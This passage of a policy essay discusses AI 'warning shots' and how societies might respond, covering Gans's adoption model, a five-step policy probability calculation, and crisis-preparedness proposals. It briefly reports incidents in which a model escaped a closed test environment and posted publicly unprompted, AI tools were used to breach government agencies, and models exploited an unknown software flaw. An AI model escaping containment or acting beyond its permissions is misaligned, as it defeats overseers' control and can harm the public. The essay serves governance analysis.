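Repeated small events may instead come to seem normal. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists earlier incidents that drew much less reaction than the July break-in. In one, a hacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In another, Anthropic's Mythos model escaped a closed test environment and posted on public websites without being told to. Anthropic disclosed this inside a 244-page document. The essay suggests that the July break-in got more attention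 partly because the AI companies themselves stressed that it mattered. But it was also more serious technically, since OpenAI's models found and used a previously unknown software flaw, and that may explain some of the difference.

People inside AI companies, who know the most about the danger, may get used to such events first and so be the least surprised by them. *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam* reports that an OpenAI employee told TIME the break-in felt like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

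### Should society adopt AI quickly to find its harms?

The economist Joshua Gans suggests that it may be right to let some harms happen. His economic model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) covers dangers that show up only when people use a technology, so society learns nothing about them by waiting. If it adopts AI quickly, it soon discovers any harm and can stop.

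The model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI without knowing whether it is harmful. Each unit of use brings a benefit *b*. There is a probability *μ* that AI is harmful, in which case each unit also does damage *d*, which is greater than *b*. The more people use AI, the likelier they are to discover the harm, and full adoption always reveals it. The planner then stops if AI is harmful and continues if it isn't. If *δ* is the weight the planner gives to the second period, the expected value of full adoption is

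$$b-\mu d+\delta(1-\mu)b$$

The first two terms are the result of the first period. The last is the later benefit, which arrives only if AI turns out to be harmless. Full adoption is worthwhile if this sum is positive, which means

$$\mu<\frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}$$

(Gans's 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff gives a plus.)

Suppose *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9. A planner who ignored the value of learning would adopt AI only if the chance of harm was below 25 percent, while one who counted it would accept up to about 39 percent. If the chance is one in three, adoption loses 0.33 on average in the first period but gains 0.60 in the second, for a net gain of 0.27.

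This depends on being able to stop. Gans also considers adoption that nobody can reverse, and finds that a planner who is optimistic about AI should then start more slowly. Reality probably lies between the two cases. If *r* is the chance that society actually stops once it knows of the harm, the expected value of full adoption becomes

$$b-\mu d+\delta\left[(1-\mu)b-\mu(1-r)(d-b)\right]$$

With the same numbers and a one-in-three chance of harm, the results are as follows.

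| Chance that society stops (*r*) | Expected value of full adoption |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.27 |
| 70% | about 0 |
| 50% | −0.18 |
| 0% | −0.63 |

In this example, rapid adoption makes sense only if society is at least 70 percent likely to stop when it should.

Governments can sometimes force a company to withdraw a model. Klonick notes that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic take its most advanced models off the market. Anthropic could cut off access because the models ran on computers it controlled. But customers could still use other models, and withdrawing the newest models is much easier than giving up AI.

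Adoption is harder to reverse when users have substitutes. Platformer reports that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. A government that withdraws a product may therefore only move its users to a foreign rival. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A collective trap would make it even harder to stop using AI.

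In the RAND exercises, many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI agent. Their doubts are weak evidence about real systems, because the scenario assumed the agent had already spread around the world. Gans similarly worries that by the time a harm appears, developers may have gone too far with one design to switch to a safer one. He suggests funding alternative designs early.

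The model also assumes that the damage stops when people stop using AI. That is reasonable for many of the harms Gans has in mind, such as misinformation, but not for a disaster that kills everyone. Testing could reveal some dangers without wide adoption, so society would not need to rush adoption to learn about them. The 2026 break-ins came to light through tests rather than ordinary use, although the tests failed to keep outsiders safe. Tests are less useful for detecting slow social effects, such as those of a whole school joining a social network.

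### The chance that every step succeeds

A lasting change in policy takes five steps: people notice the event, blame AI, change their beliefs, change the policy and keep it. Suppose each step has a 70 percent chance of happening, given that the one before it has happened. The chance that all five happen is

$$0.7^5\approx 0.17$$

or about 17 percent. A process can therefore usually fail even if every part of it usually works.

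| Chances at the five steps | Chance that all five happen |
|---|---|
| All 70% | 17% |
| One at 90%, the others at 70% | 22% |
| All 90% | 59% |
| One at 20%, the others at 70% | 5% |
| One at 40%, the others at 70% | 10% |

An extra 20 percentage points raises the overall chance most when it is added to the least likely step. Raising a step's probability from 20 to 40 percent doubles the overall chance, while raising it from 70 to 90 percent increases the overall chance by less than a third.

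The 17 percent figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the chance of each step, and those chances would differ between a blackout and a slow rise in fraud. Steps can also be skipped or happen in a different order. A regulator might act before the public has heard of the event, and a company might change its product to avoid a lawsuit without changing its mind about the danger. These other routes make 17 percent too low. On the other hand, the calculation counts any lasting policy as a success, even a harmful one.

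Several warning shots would offer more chances to change policy than one, but those chances would not be independent. The same lobby or divided legislature could block a response to every event, and people might pay less attention each time. If five events each had an independent 17 percent chance of changing policy, at least one would do so about 60 percent of the time, so the actual chance is probably lower.

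The calculation also matters for Gans's model, in which the planner stops using AI as soon as the harm appears. A real government would first have to get through most of these steps. If it succeeded only 17 percent of the time, it would fall far short of the 70 percent needed to justify rapid adoption in the example.

### Preparing for each step

Noticing an event depends mostly on AI companies, because outsiders can't see much of what happens inside them. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* proposes that outside auditors watch how companies use their models internally, that companies keep logs whenever they run an untested model, and that they always report serious incidents. Common definitions would help too. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists the current system's main weaknesses, including unclear definitions, late detection,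 and response capacity that exists only on paper.

Logs would also help investigators establish whether AI caused the harm. Players in the RAND exercises wanted a government team that could quickly analyse an AI system and trace an attack to its source, probably with help from AI companies. Smith and colleagues also report "no-regret" steps that make sense whoever is responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government that took these steps first would have more time to work out who or what was responsible.

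Changing beliefs is harder to prepare for. Elmore would teach the public about the danger in general rather than particular scenarios, since the real event will probably differ from any of them. Wilkinson and colleagues want officials and experts to plan how they would explain an AI crisis without causing panic or blaming the wrong cause. Trusted speakers may matter as much as a good explanation, and an AI company explaining its own accident has an interest in how people understand it.

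The most useful preparation for changing policy is probably a proposal that officials can adopt quickly. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance, in separate parts that governments could adopt as needed, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks. They would also give government AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis and define beforehand what triggers those powers. The plan's weak point is that rival governments would have to agree on the limits before anything has gone wrong. Earlier laws drew on proposals that were already prepared, which gives some reason to try, but some of those proposals fitted the disaster badly, so it would be safer to prepare several for different kinds of failure.

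Someone also needs the authority to act. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* raises the question of who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing makes AI harder for officials to ignore when they plan, though it doesn't show that they would know what to do.

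Rehearsals can expose such gaps. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in an AI crisis. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out that researchers have written much about preventing a loss of control over AI but very little about what to do afterwards. His proposed framework covers containing the system and keeping essential services running.

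Some preparation would help even if no warning shot came. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting the files that contain advanced models and building a stronger safety culture at AI companies. Both would reduce the chance of a disaster and help people respond to one.

To make a policy last, governments can write rules that operate without further votes. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began scoring the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure would do. A bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. A similar rule for AI could require extra checks for any model above a set level of capability, even after the public had stopped thinking about the accident that prompted it. Lawmakers could also set a date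 to review the rule. That would give opponents a chance to weaken it, but it would also make it easier to correct a law written in a hurry for the wrong kind of accident.
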